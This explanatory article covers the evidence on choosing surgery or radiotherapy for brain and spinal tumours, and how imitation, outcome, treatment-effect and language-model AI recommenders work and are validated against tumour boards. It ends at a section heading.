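# AI recommendations for choosing surgery or radiotherapy in brain and spine tumours: validation and clinician oversight

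## When do surgery and radiotherapy compete as treatments for brain and spine tumours?

Some brain and spine tumours start there, while others, called metastases, spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body, often in the lung or breast. Surgeons can remove many of these tumours, and radiation oncologists can treat many with radiation. The tumour's size, position or type often determines which treatment comes first. When it does not, either may be a reasonable first treatment, and researchers have built or tried AI models that recommend one or the other for a particular patient. How useful such a model could be depends on how many patients face this choice and how much is known about which treatment works better for them.

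### What each treatment can do

Resection, the surgical removal of all or part of a tumour, relieves pressure on the surrounding brain far faster than radiotherapy can. It also provides tissue for a pathologist to examine, which radiotherapy does not. This matters even in patients with a known cancer. *Review of Current Principles of the Diagnosis and Management of Brain Metastases* (Brenner and Patel, 2022) points out that a solitary brain mass in such a patient is usually a metastasis but occasionally a primary brain tumour, the spread of a second cancer, or no tumour at all. However, resection requires an anaesthetic, leaves a wound, carries some risk of nerve damage, and may leave tumour cells behind.

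Radiation kills tumour cells over days to months, so any pressure from the tumour persists in the meantime. Doctors measure the dose in gray (Gy). Conventional external beam radiotherapy covers a fairly broad area, and the healthy tissue inside that area limits the dose. Stereotactic radiosurgery aims a high dose precisely at a small target in one or a few sessions and, despite its name, involves no incision. Whole-brain radiotherapy reaches every tumour deposit in the brain, including those too small to show on a scan, but it also irradiates normal brain and can damage memory and thinking in the long term. Adjuvant radiotherapy, which follows surgery to lower the risk that the tumour returns, can take any of these forms.

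### Brain metastases

Large size is the clearest reason to operate. Brenner and Patel recommend resection as the first-line treatment for local control of tumours above 3 cm, because these respond less well to every kind of radiotherapy. Surgeons also operate to relieve dangerous pressure, and sometimes so that a patient can stop taking steroids that interfere with immunotherapy. Radiotherapy is clearly preferable for tumours in the brainstem, thalamus or basal ganglia, where surgery would risk a serious deficit, and it is usually preferable for patients with many metastases or in poor general health.

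That leaves patients with one or very few small, accessible metastases who are fit enough for an operation. They are a minority, and researchers have struggled to recruit them for trials. Fiore, Tariciotti and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery vs. Radiosurgery for Patients with Localized Metastatic Brain Disease*, screened thousands of records and included three randomised trials with 353 patients. The pooled hazard ratio for death, which compares death rates between the two groups, was 1.01. Its confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 2.32, which is compatible with either treatment doubling the death rate seen with the other. Fiore and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as very low.

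Even the figure of 353 overstates the evidence. The largest trial, EORTC 22952-26001, randomised patients between whole-brain radiotherapy and observation after their doctors had chosen surgery or radiosurgery, so its comparison of surgery with radiosurgery is not randomised. The other two trials closed early because they recruited too few patients. According to *Treatment of Brain Metastasis from Lung Cancer*, one had recruited 19, and the other had 64 in its final analysis.

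The 64-patient trial is more informative. *The Role of Surgery, Radiosurgery and Whole Brain Radiation Therapy* reports that 33 patients had resection followed by whole-brain radiotherapy and 31 had radiosurgery alone, all for tumours of 3 cm or less. Survival did not differ between the groups. New metastases elsewhere in the brain were more common after radiosurgery, as expected, since only the surgical group received whole-brain radiotherapy. The radiosurgery group reported better quality of life at six weeks, but the groups were similar by six months.

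The trial evidence is somewhat better on whether adding surgery to whole-brain radiotherapy helps patients with a single metastasis. The table of trials in *Management of single brain metastasis* shows median survival of 9.2 months with surgery and 3.5 without in a 1990 trial of 48 patients, and 10 months with surgery and 6 without in a 1993 trial of 63. A later trial of 84 patients found no gain (5.6 months with surgery, 6.3 without), according to *The Management of Brain Metastases in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. A likely reason, according to *Clinical practice guideline on the optimal radiotherapeutic management of brain metastases*, is that its patients were in worse general condition and more of them had active cancer outside the brain. None of these trials compared surgery with radiosurgery, so they don't show which is better for a patient who could have either.

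### Vestibular schwannoma and meningioma

A vestibular schwannoma is a benign tumour on the balance nerve, close to the nerves for hearing and facial movement. Besides surgery and radiotherapy, doctors can wait and repeat the scan. *To implant or not to implant* cites a 2012 study of 212 untreated tumours in which 66% grew over time and the rest did not, so many patients can put off treatment, though their hearing may get worse while they wait.

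Surgeons generally operate on tumours that are larger than 3 cm or compress the brainstem. For smaller ones, *Tinnitus after treatment of vestibular schwannoma* describes tumour control as equal after surgery and radiosurgery, so the choice depends on how each treatment affects hearing, facial movement and other functions. Radiosurgery is increasingly chosen on that basis.

However, "control" can mean either that a tumour shrinks or that it stays stable. In *Comparative analysis of stereotactic radiosurgery and microsurgery for vestibular schwannoma*, which covered one hospital's patients, surgery reduced the tumour's area by a median of about 76%, while radiosurgery kept the tumour stable. The difference may not matter to a patient with no pressure symptoms. Doctors chose the treatment partly by the tumour's characteristics, so the two groups differed before treatment, and the analysis was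 intended only to generate hypotheses. Randomised comparisons of surgery with radiosurgery are lacking for this tumour.

For larger schwannomas, the debate is over how much of the tumour to remove. Many surgeons report good facial function in only 27% to 58% of patients after complete removal, according to *Planned Subtotal Resection following Stereotactic Radiosurgery*. Some teams therefore deliberately remove only part of the tumour and use radiosurgery to control the rest.

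Meningiomas grow from the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Most are benign and slow-growing, and doctors often just monitor a small one that causes no symptoms. Surgery is the usual choice for a large, accessible tumour that presses on the brain. It also provides tissue for a pathologist to determine the grade, which helps predict how likely the tumour is to return. Radiotherapy is safer for a small tumour at the base of the skull that surrounds nerves or an artery, or for a patient too frail for an operation. Either treatment is reasonable when a small, accessible meningioma starts to grow in a fit patient. Randomised comparisons of the two are lacking here too. Trials in meningioma have instead tested whether patients benefit from radiotherapy after surgery.

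### Spinal metastases and the Patchell trial

Treatment of a spinal metastasis is usually palliative, aiming to relieve pain, keep the patient walking and keep the spine stable. Surgery is clearly needed when the bone can no longer bear load, because radiation does not restore stability. Radiotherapy is clearly preferable for a radiosensitive tumour in a stable spine with no pressure on the cord. *Current Concepts in the Management and Treatment of Spinal Metastases* (Palacio Giraldo, Dammerer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends radiotherapy or purely supportive care for most patients with less than three months to live. The hardest decisions concern tumours that touch or compress the spinal cord.

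There is a substantial randomised trial for these cases. The older operation was laminectomy, in which the surgeon removes the bony arch at the back of the vertebra. More than 85% of the tumours that compress the cord start in the vertebral body, in front of the cord, so laminectomy relieved the pressure only indirectly. A small randomised trial in 1980 suggested that radiotherapy alone did as well as laminectomy plus radiotherapy, and radiotherapy became the standard. According to Patchell in *New Developments in the Surgical Management of Spinal Cord Compression*, the neglected alternative was to approach the tumour directly, remove as much of it as possible and stabilise the spine in the same operation.

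Roy Patchell and his colleagues tested that operation in *Direct decompressive surgical resection in the treatment of spinal cord compression* (2005), randomising 101 patients. Fifty had surgery within 24 hours of entering the study and radiotherapy within the following two weeks; 51 had radiotherapy alone. Both groups were to receive ten doses of 3 Gy. The investigators had planned to enrol 200 patients but stopped at an interim analysis under a preset rule.

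| Outcome | Surgery plus radiotherapy | Radiotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Able to walk after treatment | 42 of 50 (84%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Regained walking, among those unable to walk at entry | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Median time able to walk | 122 days | 13 days |
| Median survival | 126 days | 100 days |

Surgery did not lengthen hospital stays or increase early deaths. Healio (2005), a medical news outlet, reported that both groups stayed in hospital for about 10 days on average, and that 6% of surgical patients died within 30 days, compared with 14% of the other group.

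The result applies less widely than its fame suggests. The investigators excluded patients with very radiosensitive tumours, several sites of compression, or complete paralysis for more than 48 hours, and Patchell warned against using the trial to justify surgery for everyone with cord compression. Trials stopped early for benefit also tend to overestimate it. Critics have pointed to possible selection bias and to unusually poor results in the radiotherapy group. *Impact of decompressive laminectomy on the functional outcome of patients* notes these objections but still accepts the case for surgery.

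A later comparison found a smaller benefit from surgery. In *Radiotherapy with or without Decompressive Surgery for Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression*, Rades, Küchler and colleagues (2022) matched 79 patients who had surgery plus radiotherapy with 79 who had radiotherapy alone. Muscle function improved more often after surgery, but the groups did not differ significantly in survival or in the share of patients able to walk. Matching cannot remove every difference between patients whose doctors chose surgery and those whose doctors did not, so the study casts more doubt on the size of the 2005 effect than on its direction.

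The trial also compared surgery plus conventional radiotherapy with conventional radiotherapy alone. It had no radiosurgery group and no surgery-only group. It showed only that adding surgery to conventional radiotherapy helped selected patients.

### NOMS, an explicit rule without AI

Clinicians wrote rules for this decision long before anyone trained a model on it. The best known are those of NOMS (neurologic, oncologic, mechanical and systemic), a framework that the spine team at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed over about 15 years. *The NOMS Framework* (Laufer, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) sets out its steps. An invented example of a patient facing this decision is a 62-year-old woman whose kidney cancer has spread to a vertebra in the middle of her back. Her legs have weakened over two days, but she can still walk.

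**Neurologic.** The doctor grades spinal cord compression on an MRI scan. At grade 0, the tumour stays within the bone. At grades 1a to 1c, it extends towards the cord without compressing it. At grade 2, it compresses the cord but some of the surrounding fluid is still visible, and at grade 3 none is. Her scan shows grade 3.

The next step, the oncologic assessment, is to judge how the tumour responds to conventional radiotherapy. Lymphoma and myeloma respond well, while kidney cancer, melanoma and sarcoma respond poorly. Radiosurgery can control resistant tumours, but the dose they need may be more than the spinal cord can tolerate. Laufer and colleagues take 14 Gy as the most that any point of the cord can safely receive, and they report that every treatment failure in one analysis involved a part of the target that had received less than 15 Gy. When the tumour touches the cord, as in this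 patient, no radiation plan can satisfy both limits. A gap of about 2 mm is enough, because the dose falls steeply over that distance. The surgeon therefore removes only the tumour next to the cord, in an operation called separation surgery, and leaves the rest for radiosurgery.

**Mechanical.** The doctor then scores the spine's instability from 0 to 18 on the Spinal Instability Neoplastic Score, using six items such as pain on movement, alignment and collapse of the vertebra. According to *Predictive Modeling for Spinal Metastatic Disease* (Shah and Schwab, 2024), patients who score 0 to 6 may need no stabilisation, and those who score 13 to 18 would benefit from it. Suppose she scores 9. *The Conundrum of Spinal Metastases* (Iliescu, Rotariu and colleagues, 2025) leaves scores of 7 to 12 to case-by-case discussion, whereas Palacio Giraldo and colleagues advise stabilising any spine that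 is not scored as stable. Since she needs an operation anyway, the surgeon can stabilise her spine with screws and rods at the same time.

The final input is **systemic**: whether she can withstand the treatment and will live long enough to benefit from it. The usual threshold is an expected survival of about three months. Drugs are controlling her other metastases and her oncologist expects her to live for more than a year, so the operation goes ahead. This is probably the weakest of the four inputs. Shah and Schwab report that doctors' survival estimates are consistently inaccurate and too optimistic.

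The plan is therefore separation surgery with stabilisation, followed by radiosurgery. Iliescu and colleagues recommend giving the radiosurgery within two to four weeks if the wound has healed. The plan can be completely different if one fact about the patient changes.

| Change to the patient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Myeloma instead of kidney cancer | Conventional radiotherapy despite the grade 3 compression, with stabilisation only if the spine needs it |
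| Grade 1b compression instead of grade 3 | Radiosurgery without decompression |
| Grade 1b compression and an instability score of 15 | Stabilisation as well as radiosurgery |
| Expected survival of six weeks | Usually no operation; one session of conventional radiotherapy for pain, or supportive care |

Anyone can trace a recommendation to the fact that produced it, and dispute it. The rule still has gaps. In 2013 Laufer and colleagues left the treatment of grade 1c compression undefined. They require decompression for resistant tumours at grades 2 and 3, but Palacio Giraldo and colleagues allow radiotherapy alone for some patients at those grades who have no neurological symptoms. *Role of Decompressive Surgery in Neurologically Intact Patients* also finds the evidence for surgery far less clear in people whose nerves still work normally, because the 2005 trial did not study them.

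The evidence for separation surgery comes mainly from case series. In one series of 186 patients, mostly with resistant tumours, the one-year rate of local progression after separation surgery and radiosurgery was 4.1% with a single high dose and 9.0% with three smaller doses. These rates are low, but when Laufer and colleagues wrote, no study had compared this limited operation with a more complete removal.

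### Tumour boards and combined treatment

No single specialist has all the information that NOMS requires, or that decisions about brain tumours require. Hospitals therefore bring such cases to a tumour board, a meeting of specialists. The radiologist shows the scans and the pathologist reports on any tissue. The surgeon judges what an operation could remove and at what risk, the radiation oncologist judges what dose the surrounding tissue would tolerate, and the medical oncologist describes the available drugs and the likely course of the disease. For spinal tumours, *The NOMS approach to metastatic tumors* (2023) adds interventional and pain specialists. The board agrees on a recommendation, which the patient can accept or decline, and another board may well make a different recommendation for the same patient.

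The board often recommends both treatments in sequence. After surgeons remove a brain metastasis, radiation oncologists commonly treat the cavity, and researchers are now studying how best to do that. HealthDay's *ASTRO* (2026) reported a trial of 242 patients who had all had a tumour of at least 2 cm removed. Radiosurgery over several sessions controlled the surgical site at one year in 87% of patients, compared with 81% for a single session. Median survival was 29 months with several sessions and 20 months with one. HealthDay's *ASCO* (2026) covered the ROADS trial, in which both groups also had surgery and differed only in how they then received radiation.

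Sometimes neither surgery nor radiotherapy comes first. Brenner and Patel describe patients with melanoma and symptomless brain metastases who received combination immunotherapy alone. Of these patients, 72% survived, and the three-year progression-free rate was 54%. Brenner and Patel see a limited role for drugs when a large tumour threatens the brain. When the tumour is small and symptomless, the board may have to decide whether the patient needs local treatment yet.

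An AI model that can answer only "surgery" or "radiotherapy" cannot give a suitable answer for that patient. It also could not recommend the plan for the woman with kidney cancer, whose surgeon removes a few millimetres of tumour so that radiosurgery can safely treat the rest.

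## How does an AI model arrive at a recommendation?

NOMS makes recommendations by applying thresholds written by people, but most AI models have no such thresholds. Instead, developers choose something in past patients' records for the model to reproduce, called the training target. They then run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to that target. The meaning of a recommendation therefore depends on which target they chose.

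Developers can train models for different tasks. An imitation model reproduces doctors' treatment choices. An outcome model predicts how patients fare after a particular treatment. A treatment-effect model estimates how much better or worse a patient would fare with surgery than with radiotherapy. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is trained to reproduce text and takes a written case description as input instead of a table of measurements.

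### Models that imitate past decisions

To build an imitation model, developers collect what doctors knew about each patient before treatment, such as tumour size and symptoms, and pair it with the treatment the patient received. The algorithm finds combinations of these facts that separate patients who had one treatment from those who had another. For a new patient, the model outputs the treatment those doctors would probably have chosen, often with a probability.

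Profant, Bureš and colleagues (2021), in *Decision making on vestibular schwannoma treatment*, built models of this kind from 388 check-ups of 93 patients at a Prague hospital. All the patients were initially monitored with repeat scans; 53 stayed on monitoring and 40 went on to active treatment. Active treatment could mean surgery or radiotherapy, so the models separate waiting from treating but cannot be used to choose between the two treatments.

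The inputs were hearing tests in both ears, speech tests in the affected ear, the tumour's largest diameter and its Koos grade, which runs from 1 for a tumour inside the ear canal to 4 for one that compresses the brainstem. After discarding incomplete records, the team had 184 check-ups with 38 variables each. They used half for training, 30% for tuning and 20% (about 37 check-ups) for testing. They tried six ways of selecting variables with six classification algorithms, including decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks.

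The best of these 36 combinations, a neural network, classified 89% of the test check-ups correctly. That figure is probably too high, partly because the best of 36 results on about 37 check-ups will owe something to luck. The team also treated every check-up as independent and split them at random, so the same patient's check-ups could end up in both the training and the test data. Since a slow-growing tumour looks much the same from one visit to the next, some test cases may have closely resembled training cases.

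Five variables carried most of the information: the Koos grade, the volume at which the patient could make out speech, and three measures derived from the hearing tests. Accuracy improved when the team dropped the other 33. A single decision tree built on these five was right about 80% of the time and is easy to read. In one branch of the published tree, Koos grade 2 leads to active treatment, while any other grade, including those for larger tumours, leads to waiting. Only 30 check-ups reached that branch, so this is probably due to chance. A surgeon reading the tree could notice the oddity and discount it, but a similar one in the neural network would be very hard to find.

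In a second analysis, Profant and colleagues used changes over time in 42 patients. The resulting decision tree has only two steps. If the Koos grade has changed since the last check-up, it recommends treatment. If not, it recommends treatment when the tumour's measured size is trending upward. This is close to the usual rule for patients under observation, which is to treat the tumour if it grows. The model learned the doctors' rule from their decisions, as an imitation model should, but that is not evidence that the rule is good.

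The paper describes predicting the "need" for active treatment, but its target records only whether patients received it. The data also exclude tinnitus and vertigo, to keep them objective, although the paper says that worsening symptoms can strongly influence the decision, as can the patient's preferences and the surgeon's experience. If a patient chose treatment because the dizziness had become unbearable, the model was trained to predict that choice from hearing thresholds and tumour size instead.

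A model can also learn to imitate physicians on narrower decisions, such as the radiosurgery dose for brain metastases. Cao, Kunaprayoon and Ren (2023), in *Interpretable AI-assisted clinical decision making (CDM) for dose prescription in radiosurgery*, trained a model on 152 patients for whom eight physicians had prescribed one of four dose schedules, from a single dose of about 24 Gy to five doses of 6 Gy. The inputs were CT images, outlines of the tumour and nearby organs, and eight clinical facts. The model reproduced the prescription for 131 patients (86%).

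One version of Cao's model also reported how much each input contributed to its output. The tumour's size, shape and location counted for 34%, its position relative to vulnerable organs for 35%, and the patient's age for 2%. A physician ranked the inputs similarly. Such weights help a doctor check whether a model relies on sensible information, but not whether the prescriptions were the best ones. Because every patient had radiosurgery, the model also can't help decide whether to operate.

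### A model whose structure can be inspected

Developers can also build a model by hand, for example as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact or a decision, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. Each node has a table that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. A doctor enters the known facts, and the software calculates the probabilities of the rest.

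*A Treatment Decision Support Model for Laryngeal Cancer Based on Bayesian Networks* (Hikal, Gaebel and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bayesian network for cancer of the voice box, where surgery and radiotherapy are also alternatives. The network has nine nodes and 18 arrows. Three nodes describe the tumour's extent, its spread to lymph nodes and its spread to distant organs. A fourth records whether the patient can tolerate chemotherapy, and the other five represent treatments. The team entered the probabilities by hand from American treatment guidelines. For a fairly small tumour that has spread to one lymph node but no further, in a patient who can tolerate chemotherapy, the network gives surgery a probability of 74%.

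A specialist who disagrees with the 74% can open the table, find the entry it came from and ask why the guideline supports it. The figure measures support for choosing surgery, not the chance that surgery will cure the patient. The network imitates guideline advice, and Hikal and colleagues used past tumour board decisions mainly to test it. When they tried learning the probabilities from their patients' records instead, accuracy fell, which they attribute to having only 92 usable cases.

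The network matched the record in 419 of 460 treatment decisions (91%). These decisions were the answers to five yes-or-no questions about each of 92 patients, and some of the questions were easy. In the full group of 97 patients, 80 had surgery, so always recommending surgery would have been right for about 82% of them, compared with the network's 91%. Only three had radiotherapy alone, so never recommending it would have been right for about 97%, compared with the network's 98%. The network scored 100% on immunotherapy, but no patient received any. On chemotherapy, it was right 73% of the time.

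To stay readable, the network can include only a few facts about the patient. Hikal and colleagues reduced their original map to what they could build and test, so their network omits most of what a tumour board discusses about the person. A similar network for brain metastases would need nodes for the tumour's position, pressure on the brain, the number of metastases and the state of the cancer elsewhere, and its tables would grow quickly with the number of combinations.

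### Models that predict the outcome of one treatment

An outcome model instead predicts what will happen to a patient after a particular treatment. Its developers train it on patients who all had that treatment, using the facts known beforehand and what happened afterwards.

The THINKERS models, from a group at the University of Pittsburgh, do this for patients treated with the Gamma Knife, a machine for radiosurgery. *Therapeutic hybrid intelligence with neural and knowledge-based expert reasoning for SRS* (Reyes, Niranjan and Hadjipanayis, 2026) describes the version for breast cancer metastases, which was trained and tested on data from 3,098 tumours in 504 patients. Its inputs include the patient's age, general condition, type of breast cancer and drug treatment, the tumour's volume and location, and the details of the radiation plan. It is trained to predict the time until local failure,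 when the treated tumour grows again.

The model divides the follow-up into intervals that end at 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. For each interval, it estimates the hazard: the probability that the tumour fails in that interval if it has been under control until then. Three neural networks each produce a set of hazards, and another network decides how to weight the three sets for the tumour in question. (Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, though the "experts" are networks and not people.) The chance that the tumour is still under control after *k* intervals follows by multiplication:

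control after *k* intervals = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₖ)

Here *h*₁ is the hazard in the first interval, *h*₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. If the first four hazards were 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, the chance of control at 12 months would be 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 87%, and the risk of failure about 13%. Working in intervals also lets the developers use data from patients with short follow-up. A patient whose last scan was at six months still provides information about the first two intervals.

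The radiation dose at the tumour's edge is one of the inputs, so a doctor can enter several doses and compare the predictions. The software recommends the dose with the longest predicted time to failure. If doses are nearly tied, it chooses the one with the best predicted control at 12 months, and if they are still tied, the lower dose. For a 54-year-old woman with five metastases, it recommended 20 Gy for the smallest, 18 Gy for three others and 16 Gy for the largest, which lay deep in the thalamus. The model had predicted the highest risk of failure for the largest tumour, which grew again at nine months. The other four remained under control.

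Reyes and colleagues held back 619 tumours from 100 patients for testing. They kept each patient's tumours together in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the problem in the Prague study. On the test tumours, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.781. If one picks at random a tumour that failed within 12 months and one that did not, the model gives the first a higher risk about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. All the patients came from a single hospital.

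The Journal of Neuro-Oncology published a version for vestibular schwannoma in June 2026. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, reports that this version used the records of 686 patients and predicted tumour progression with AUCs between 0.807 and 0.859, depending on the time point. It also predicts side effects, and scored 0.875 for hearing loss. Omnicuris also lists a version for glioblastoma, an aggressive primary brain tumour.

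### Why a prediction about radiosurgery does not settle the choice

HearingTracker's *Therapeutic Hybrid Intelligence with Neural and Knowledge-based Expert Reasoning for SRS (THINKERS)*, a short news item on the schwannoma paper, suggests that such predictions could eventually help patients choose between observation, radiosurgery and surgery. They could supply one of the three figures a patient would need, the risk of failure after radiosurgery. A 30% risk would not favour surgery if the risk of failure after surgery were 40%. A model trained only on radiosurgery patients cannot estimate that second risk.

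Features that predict a poor outcome after radiosurgery often predict a poor outcome under any treatment, so a tumour with a poor outlook after radiosurgery isn't necessarily a good candidate for surgery. *Artificial intelligence improves survival prediction in patients with brain metastases* describes a model for 133 patients who had radiosurgery for a single metastasis from lung cancer. Its random forest predicted treatment failure with an AUC of 0.92, and tumour volume, diameter and the patient's age contributed most. A large tumour may also be more likely to return after an operation, and an older patient may cope less well with one. The model can't separate features that make radiosurgery a poor choice from features that worsen the outlook under any treatment.

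The predicted outcome, local failure, also covers only part of the decision. It means regrowth at the treated site, and excludes wound infection, new weakness after an operation, relief from pressure on the brain, and the value of having tissue for a pathologist to examine. Even a perfect prediction of local failure could therefore leave a patient with most of the decision still to make.

Even comparisons between radiation doses are uncertain. The Pittsburgh doctors chose each dose partly by the tumour's size and position, so the tumours given low doses differed from those given high ones. Reyes and colleagues state that their tool is not a causal estimator of the best dose. The records cannot reliably show what would happen with 2 Gy more, and they cannot show what would happen with surgery instead of radiosurgery, because none of the tumours were treated that way.

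### Models that estimate the individual treatment effect

To compare two treatments for a patient, a model needs an estimate of the outcome under each. The usual definition of the individual treatment effect is:

E[Y(surgery) − Y(radiotherapy) | patient features]

Y is the outcome, a numerical measure that the developers choose in advance. It might be months of survival, or it might be 1 for a patient who is alive without regrowth at 12 months and 0 for anyone else. Y(surgery) is the value of Y if the patient had surgery, and Y(radiotherapy) is its value if the same patient had radiotherapy instead. The minus sign gives the difference between them. E means the expected value, or average. The vertical bar means "among patients with", and the patient features are the facts entered into the model, such as age, tumour size and general condition. When a higher Y is better, a result above zero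 favours surgery and a result below zero favours radiotherapy.

Despite its name, the quantity is an average over patients who share the same features. Two such patients can respond differently because of something nobody measured.

The trial of surgery for spinal cord compression illustrates how a patient's features can change the estimated benefit of a treatment. On average, adding surgery raised the share of patients able to walk by 27 percentage points. The difference was about 44 points among patients who could not walk at entry, of whom there were 16 in each group. Subtracting these patients from the trial's totals shows that, among those who could walk at entry, 32 of 34 were able to walk with surgery and 26 of 35 without it, a difference of about 20 points. Surgery may therefore help people who have already lost the ability to walk more than it helps others, but with groups of 16,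 the gap between 44 and 20 could easily be chance.

With several features, such groups soon contain one patient or none. A model gets round this by using information from patients who are similar without being identical. A common method has four steps:

1. Divide past patients by the treatment they had.
2. Train one outcome model on the surgical patients and another on the radiotherapy patients, with the same inputs and the same outcome.
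3. Enter a new patient's features into both models.
4. Subtract the radiotherapy prediction from the surgery prediction.

An imitation model's output can be checked against the treatment the patient had, and an outcome model's prediction can be checked against a later scan. The difference between the predicted outcomes of surgery and radiotherapy is simple to calculate, but it can't be checked in this way because each patient has only one of the two treatments. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the treatments, so the two groups are comparable on average. In hospital records, doctors chose the treatments, and their reasons for choosing can bias the estimated effect.

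Developers also cannot subtract the output of any two existing models. Omnicuris describes a model from Reyes's group trained on 401 cavities that doctors irradiated after surgeons had removed a tumour. Subtracting its predictions from those of THINKERS would compare patients whom doctors had judged fit for an operation with patients who mostly had many small tumours. The models also predict different events, since one predicts regrowth in an empty cavity and the other predicts regrowth of a tumour that was never removed. Developers cannot compare treatments for patients to whom doctors always give the same one. If every patient with a metastasis above 3 cm had surgery, the radiotherapy model has no such patients to learn from, and its prediction for one is a guess.

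The choice of outcome, Y, can also change the recommendation. The 64-patient trial in brain metastases, for instance, found a difference in early quality of life but none in survival. A model trained to predict quality of life at six weeks could recommend radiosurgery for a patient, while one trained to predict tumour control at one year could recommend surgery for the same patient. Someone has to decide which outcome matters before the model is trained.

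### Large language models

A large language model can respond to the summary that a doctor already writes for a tumour board. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that a program can check. Given a case summary and a question, the model generates its answer one fragment at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The same summary can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

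The model's only information about treatment outcomes comes from what people have written about them. Its training text includes guidelines, research papers and textbooks, so its advice usually resembles published advice. The model can also give reasons, and many recent models write out long reasoning before the final answer. The same process generates both the reasons and the recommendation, and the reasons may be medically sound without accurately describing how the model reached the recommendation. In a decision tree, the path taken shows exactly how the recommendation was produced.

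A clear advantage of the free format for brain and spine tumours is that the model can suggest waiting, a drug, or an operation followed by radiosurgery. Its weakness is that the answer depends on the summary. If the summary doesn't mention that the patient takes blood thinners, there is no blank field to show that the information is missing. If the summary opens with "referred for radiosurgery", that phrase alone may push the answer towards radiosurgery.

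*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes a system in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, extracts candidate facts from imaging reports and is connected to rule-based software. The paper cites unreliable answers and opaque reasoning as limits of language models. Rule-based software gives transparent and reproducible results but handles free text badly. The researchers tested data extraction, not treatment advice. For a spinal metastasis, a hospital could in principle extract the grade of cord compression this way and then apply NOMS, so that a doctor could check both the fact and the rule.

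### One patient, four different questions

The patient and model outputs in this example are invented. A 55-year-old woman with breast cancer has a single 2.5 cm brain metastasis near the surface of the right frontal lobe, where a surgeon can reach it. She has mild headaches but is otherwise fit, and drugs are controlling her cancer elsewhere. Surgery and radiosurgery are both reasonable.

| Model | Output | Question it answers |
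|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | Surgery, 70% | What would doctors at the training hospital have chosen? |
| Outcome model | 24% risk of local failure within 12 months after 18 Gy | How likely is the tumour to grow again after radiosurgery? |
| Treatment-effect model | 4 percentage points in favour of surgery | How much would surgery change her chance of being alive without regrowth at 12 months? |
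| Large language model | Resection, then radiosurgery to the cavity | What would a plausible written answer to this case recommend? |

The 70% means that about seven in ten similar patients at that hospital had surgery. Telling her that surgery has a 70% chance of working would be a serious mistake. The 24% describes only the result of radiosurgery.

That 24% would also deserve caution if it came from THINKERS. Her 2.5 cm tumour, if spherical, has a volume of about 8.2 cm³, some 60 times the median in the breast cancer data. That median was 0.13 cm³, or about 6 mm across, and three-quarters of the tumours were smaller than 0.86 cm³. About 98% of the records also came from patients with more than one metastasis, so the training data included few patients like her, with a single metastasis.

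Only the treatment-effect model compares her two options. If it predicts a 68% chance of being alive without regrowth after surgery and 64% after radiosurgery, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Whether such a small difference justifies an operation depends on the error in both predictions and on how she feels about surgery. The language model recommended a combination that the other three did not assess, and gave no estimate of how much it would help.

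The four outputs would also respond differently to changes in practice. Suppose the brain surgeon at the hospital who most favours operating retires, and his colleagues refer more patients for radiosurgery. After retraining on the new records, the imitation model might recommend radiosurgery for the same woman, although nothing about her tumour or either treatment has changed. Suppose instead that surgeons adopt a safer operation. Her true treatment effect would immediately shift in favour of surgery, but the treatment-effect model's estimate would not reflect this until its developers added results from the new operation. The outcome model would still correctly give 24%, because radiosurgery has not changed. The language model's answer might change only after text about the operation had reached it, through further training or in the material supplied with the case.

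## How much does agreement with a tumour board show?

Researchers usually test a language model's treatment advice on summaries of cases that a tumour board has already discussed. They measure concordance, the share of cases in which the model and the board recommend the same treatment. This is quick to measure because hospitals already record their boards' decisions and researchers don't have to wait years for patients' outcomes. But agreement shows only that the model and the board made the same choice, which may have been the wrong one. And if a patient could reasonably have either treatment, the model may disagree with the board without being wrong.

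### Concordance and Cohen's kappa

Some matches are due to chance. Suppose a board recommends radiotherapy for 90% of its patients. A model that also recommended it for 90%, but picked those patients at random, would match the board in 82% of cases: 81% in which both recommend radiotherapy and 1% in which neither does. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

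Chance agreement is the share of cases expected to match if both sources kept their overall mix of answers but assigned them to patients at random. Kappa is 1 if every case matches, 0 if matches are as frequent as expected by chance, and negative if they are less frequent.

Tini, Novi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy*, provide real figures for a worked calculation. They asked ChatGPT-4 whether patients with tumours of the central nervous system should have radiotherapy after surgery. Where European guidelines gave a clear answer, they compared it with the model's. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

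| | Guidelines: radiotherapy | Guidelines: no radiotherapy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: radiotherapy | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Model: no radiotherapy | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 52 | 8 | 60 |

1. The two match in 38 + 8 = 46 of 60 cases, so observed agreement is 0.767.
2. The model recommended radiotherapy in 38 of 60 cases (0.633) and the guidelines in 52 of 60 (0.867). By chance, both would do so in 0.633 × 0.867 = 0.549 of cases.
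3. By chance, neither would do so in 0.367 × 0.133 = 0.049 of cases. Chance agreement is therefore 0.549 + 0.049 = 0.598.
4. Kappa is (0.767 − 0.598) / (1 − 0.598), or 0.42.

Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and one of 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These labels don't reflect the kind of mistake a model makes. In all 14 mismatches in this table, the guidelines recommend radiotherapy and the model did not. A model that instead recommended radiotherapy to patients who don't need it could have the same kappa.

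### ChatGPT-4 and radiotherapy after surgery

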